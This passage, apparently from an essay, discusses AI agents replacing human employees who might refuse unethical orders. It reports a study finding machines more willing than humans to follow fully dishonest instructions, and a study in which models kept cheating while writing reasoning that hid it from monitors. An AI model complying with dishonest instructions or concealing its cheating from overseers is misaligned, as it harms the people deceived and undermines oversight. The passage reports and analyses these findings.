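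Replacing people with agents may also remove some of the people who would have refused. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that machines were often more likely than humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. If an organisation used copies of a model that always complied, nobody like Gretchen Brandt would be there to refuse.

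Copying also has an advantage, because a successful correction reaches every copy, whereas each new class of students needs its own bystander training. Developers can also test a model thousands of times before anyone uses it. But retraining can hide a problem instead of fixing it. Vaid cites Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalized models when their written reasoning revealed cheating. Under heavy training, the models kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it.
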